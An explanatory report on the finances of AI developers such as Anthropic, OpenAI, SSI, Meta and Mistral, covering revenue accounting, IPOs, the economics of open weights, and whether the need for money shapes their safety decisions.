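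The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If the cloud company kept $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80. OpenAI's loss figure is also based on an adjusted profit margin, which often excludes share awards to staff. By the companies' adjusted figures for the third quarter, Anthropic made 15 cents on each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.09. The accounting differences are much too small to explain that gap.

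Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about $80.7 billion, but its operating loss was $693 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender can swap a $1 billion loan for shares now worth $10 billion, the company records a $9 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

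Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore spent about $9.4 billion of its investors' money, while its revenue since 2023 came to about $21 billion. By this rough count, customers had paid for more than two-thirds of its spending. Revenue had also overtaken computing costs. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and took in $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026 it spent nearly $9 billion on computing, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, and took in $16.3 billion.

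Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November. The offering and a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A small part of this went to existing shareholders. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or about $2 trillion including shares promised to staff.

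OpenAI has a different problem with its customers, most of whom pay nothing. About 100 million people, or 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest still cost money to serve. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a last resort. By August, advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, less than a tenth of the third-quarter loss.

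### How far SSI's $3 billion goes

SSI had raised $3 billion when Sutskever spoke to Patel in November 2025. He argued that this was closer to his rivals' research budgets than it looked, because they spend much of the money they raise on inference. A company with a product, he said, also needs engineers and salespeople and has to devote part of its research to product features.

SSI does have much lower staff costs. If each employee costs $1 million a year, its roughly 50 employees would cost $50 million a year, while Anthropic's 5,300 would cost $5.3 billion. SSI can therefore spend almost everything it raises on computing.

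The argument about inference is weaker. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that inference took less than a third of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. Sutskever answered that larger companies divide their research computing among many projects and kinds of data, so it "becomes fragmented".

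His answer could be enough. Suppose SSI spread its $3 billion over three years and put 90 per cent into computing. It would have $900 million a year, or 18 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion for research computing. If OpenAI spent less than that share on fundamentally new ways for models to learn, SSI could outspend it on that problem. Such a low share is plausible for a company that also has to improve its current models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the number. OpenAI could also move computing from other projects to a promising idea within days, which SSI can't do because it has no other projects.

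Sutskever also argued from history that new ideas don't need the most computing. Researchers built AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading method for recognising images, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people built on the transformer only because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A laboratory with 50 ideas needs enough computing to tell which of them will also keep working at larger scales. Sutskever thought SSI had enough to prove its ideas right, but he accepted that much more computing helps a company build the best possible system. He was defending $3 billion as a budget for finding a new method, not as an estimate of what superintelligence will cost.

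SSI's next deal fits that reading. When Nvidia invested in July 2026, Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. SSI expected the deal to increase its computing tenfold within 12 months, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

Reports of SSI's total funding differ. Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* that a source put Nvidia's contribution at $5 billion. Adding the $3 billion Sutskever mentioned gives $8 billion, the total Singh attributes to The Economist. Globes puts the total at $7 billion. None of these totals comes from audited accounts.

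Even the higher figure, $8 billion, is small compared with what a leading seller spends. If half of Anthropic's computing bill in early 2026 went on inference, the other half would have used up that amount in less than 11 months. SSI may also need its money to last for the 5 to 20 years that Sutskever thought a human-like learner might take. Spread over five years, $8 billion is $1.6 billion a year, and over 20 years it is $400 million a year. Unless SSI succeeds early, it will have to ask investors for more.

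When asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was concentrating on research and that "the answer to that question will reveal itself". Altman gave a similar answer in 2019, saying OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. OpenAI had a paid product about a year later. SSI has already gone longer without one, but its costs are only now rising to the level OpenAI's had reached when it started selling.

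Investors will fund research without a product, though so far on a much smaller scale than they fund companies with products. The 29 new laboratories in The Economist's count had raised $23 billion between them, and Anthropic's November share sales raised more than four times as much. If the $23 billion includes SSI's $8 billion, SSI accounts for more than a third of it.

### Why a company might give a model away

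Publishing weights brings in no money directly, so a developer that does it needs another source of income. Publishing can increase that income if the model complements something the developer sells. Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other becomes cheaper, as with printers and ink.

Suppose a business pays $6 for computing and $4 for the use of a model each time it processes a batch of documents. At $10 a batch, its customers order 100 batches, and the computing suppliers earn $600. If someone releases an equally good model for free, the price can fall to $6. If customers then order 180 batches, the computing suppliers earn $1,080. A chipmaker that collected most of the extra $480 from each of thousands of such businesses could afford to train the free model itself.

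Nvidia fits this description closely, which helps explain why it publishes its Nemotron models and defends other companies' open weights. But it gains just as much when Moonshot or DeepSeek pays for the training, so a company in its position has more reason to want free models to exist than to pay for the best one.

Advertising brought in nearly all of Meta's roughly $200 billion in revenue in 2025, so its AI models contribute to revenue less directly. Cheap AI tools help people make posts and advertisements for its apps, and free models weaken competitors that charge for theirs. Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast $115–135 billion for the year ahead. Only part of this spending is for building models, since the same chips are also used to select the posts and advertisements people see.

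Even that income has not been enough. By October, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The more a company needs investors to fund its models, the harder it is to justify giving them away. Meta now sells access to its best models.

DeepSeek started with money from High-Flyer, the investment fund Liang Wenfeng had built. That gave it freedom similar to SSI's, because Liang didn't have to show outsiders a profit. But by 2026, he was meeting investors and hoping to list the company.

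Mistral has no rich parent company and earns money by hosting models and adapting them to run on clients' own computers. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. That would pay for about six weeks of computing at the rate Anthropic was spending in early 2026.

Hosting open models is a difficult way to pay for frontier research, because rival hosts have no training costs to recover. Open models may also earn little of the money even when they are widely used. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that they processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Open models also put pressure on closed developers' prices. In September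 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent. If open models keep getting closer to the best closed ones, they could reduce the revenue that pays for the most expensive research without earning enough to replace it.

### Does the need for money bend safety decisions?

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years.

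Leike was in a position to know, and Altman replied that he was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic, a competitor that also sells products, so his move was not a protest against selling products as such. His more specific complaint was about computing. Customers' requests and safety experiments can need the same chips, and only the customers pay. SSI avoids that conflict, but its safety researchers could still lose computing to colleagues who want to make the model more capable.

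Anthropic's prospectus shows how strong the commercial incentives have become. More than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. A company in that position can't rely for long on revenue from old products while it checks a new one. Anthropic also warned in the filing that precautions could let less careful rivals pull ahead.

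Future bills add to the pressure. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, Financial Express reported. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $90 billion a year, a third more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It could get out of some contracts, but Yeni Şafak counted at least $417 billion that it would owe whatever happened to its business. Slower growth could leave Anthropic short of cash because many of these costs are fixed while customers mostly pay by use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic could afford to withhold one model for four months in early 2026, but doing so will be harder once the largest bills arrive.

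None of this proves that Anthropic has made an unsafe decision for money. Lawyers list even remote dangers in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, and Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic instead plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in an attempt to sound like a normal company.

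SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that the listing would force Anthropic to choose between its shareholders and its public purpose. Shareholders have little direct power to force that choice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh its public purpose alongside its owners' financial interests. A special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. But Anthropic must still honour its computing contracts under these arrangements. They also protect the public only if the seven founders, whose stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, put safety first.

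Investors may not always object to caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced its training delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, though they evidently didn't panic. Amodei has long argued that safety helps sales because businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). That is a good argument for making a model reliable, but it gives a company less reason to spend money on preventing a pandemic, because most of the people at risk are not its customers.

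Altman said on 12 September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public because the company had to work out what safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A private company can explain a costly pause to a few large investors without facing an immediate fall in a public share price.

Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for delaying its listing. In June, while technology shares were volatile, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*. OpenAI wrote that month that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be public in 2027 and that the money raised in March gave it flexibility. So OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay before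 Altman gave safety as the reason. Its heavy losses would also have made an early listing awkward next to Anthropic's. Still, later in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, the kind of decision Altman had said the company needed room to make.

SSI has no sales figures to show investors. Some may be pressing for a launch, if August's rumour is right, but Nvidia invested after seeing the research privately. If other investors also accept private demonstrations, SSI can keep raising money without releasing anything. The company would then depend on a few people whose main expertise may be in chips or finance, and who profit if it moves quickly.

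### Does the principle follow the money?

Each company's stated principle suits its finances. OpenAI sells access to models and believes releasing them makes AI safer. Nvidia sells chips and wants models to be free. SSI has no product revenue to lose and believes products distract from safety. Some companies also changed their practice when their finances changed. OpenAI turned to a product soon after saying a product would change its focus, and Meta began withholding its best weights around the time it started charging for its models.

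However, the order of events doesn't always fit. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when it had no product to sell and gave each version away. Sutskever argued for less openness in January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch and years before it had any commercially valuable secrets. He also chose his funding to suit his plan: he turned down Meta's offer for SSI and looked for investors willing to wait.

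Companies with similar sources of income also behave differently. Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising, yet in 2023 Meta published Llama 2 and Google launched Gemini as a hosted service. Money may still explain the difference, since Google has a large cloud business to sell models through and Meta does not. But if every exception is explained by a finer financial distinction, no decision could count as evidence against the theory that money explains these choices.

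Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence. Anthropic withheld the first Claude from the public in 2022, and Amodei says it gave up much of its lead by holding back Mythos. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in a quarter when the company lost $10.9 billion. Money alone does not easily explain these choices, although a company might accept a loss now to avoid lawsuits, regulation or a ruined reputation later.

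Both companies could afford these sacrifices, and neither has had to choose between its safety principles and its survival. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in the bank by the summer of 2026, and OpenAI was selling a replacement for the shelved model within about two months. SSI could be the first to face that choice if its money runs low before its system is ready, because selling an early version would then be the quickest way to raise more.
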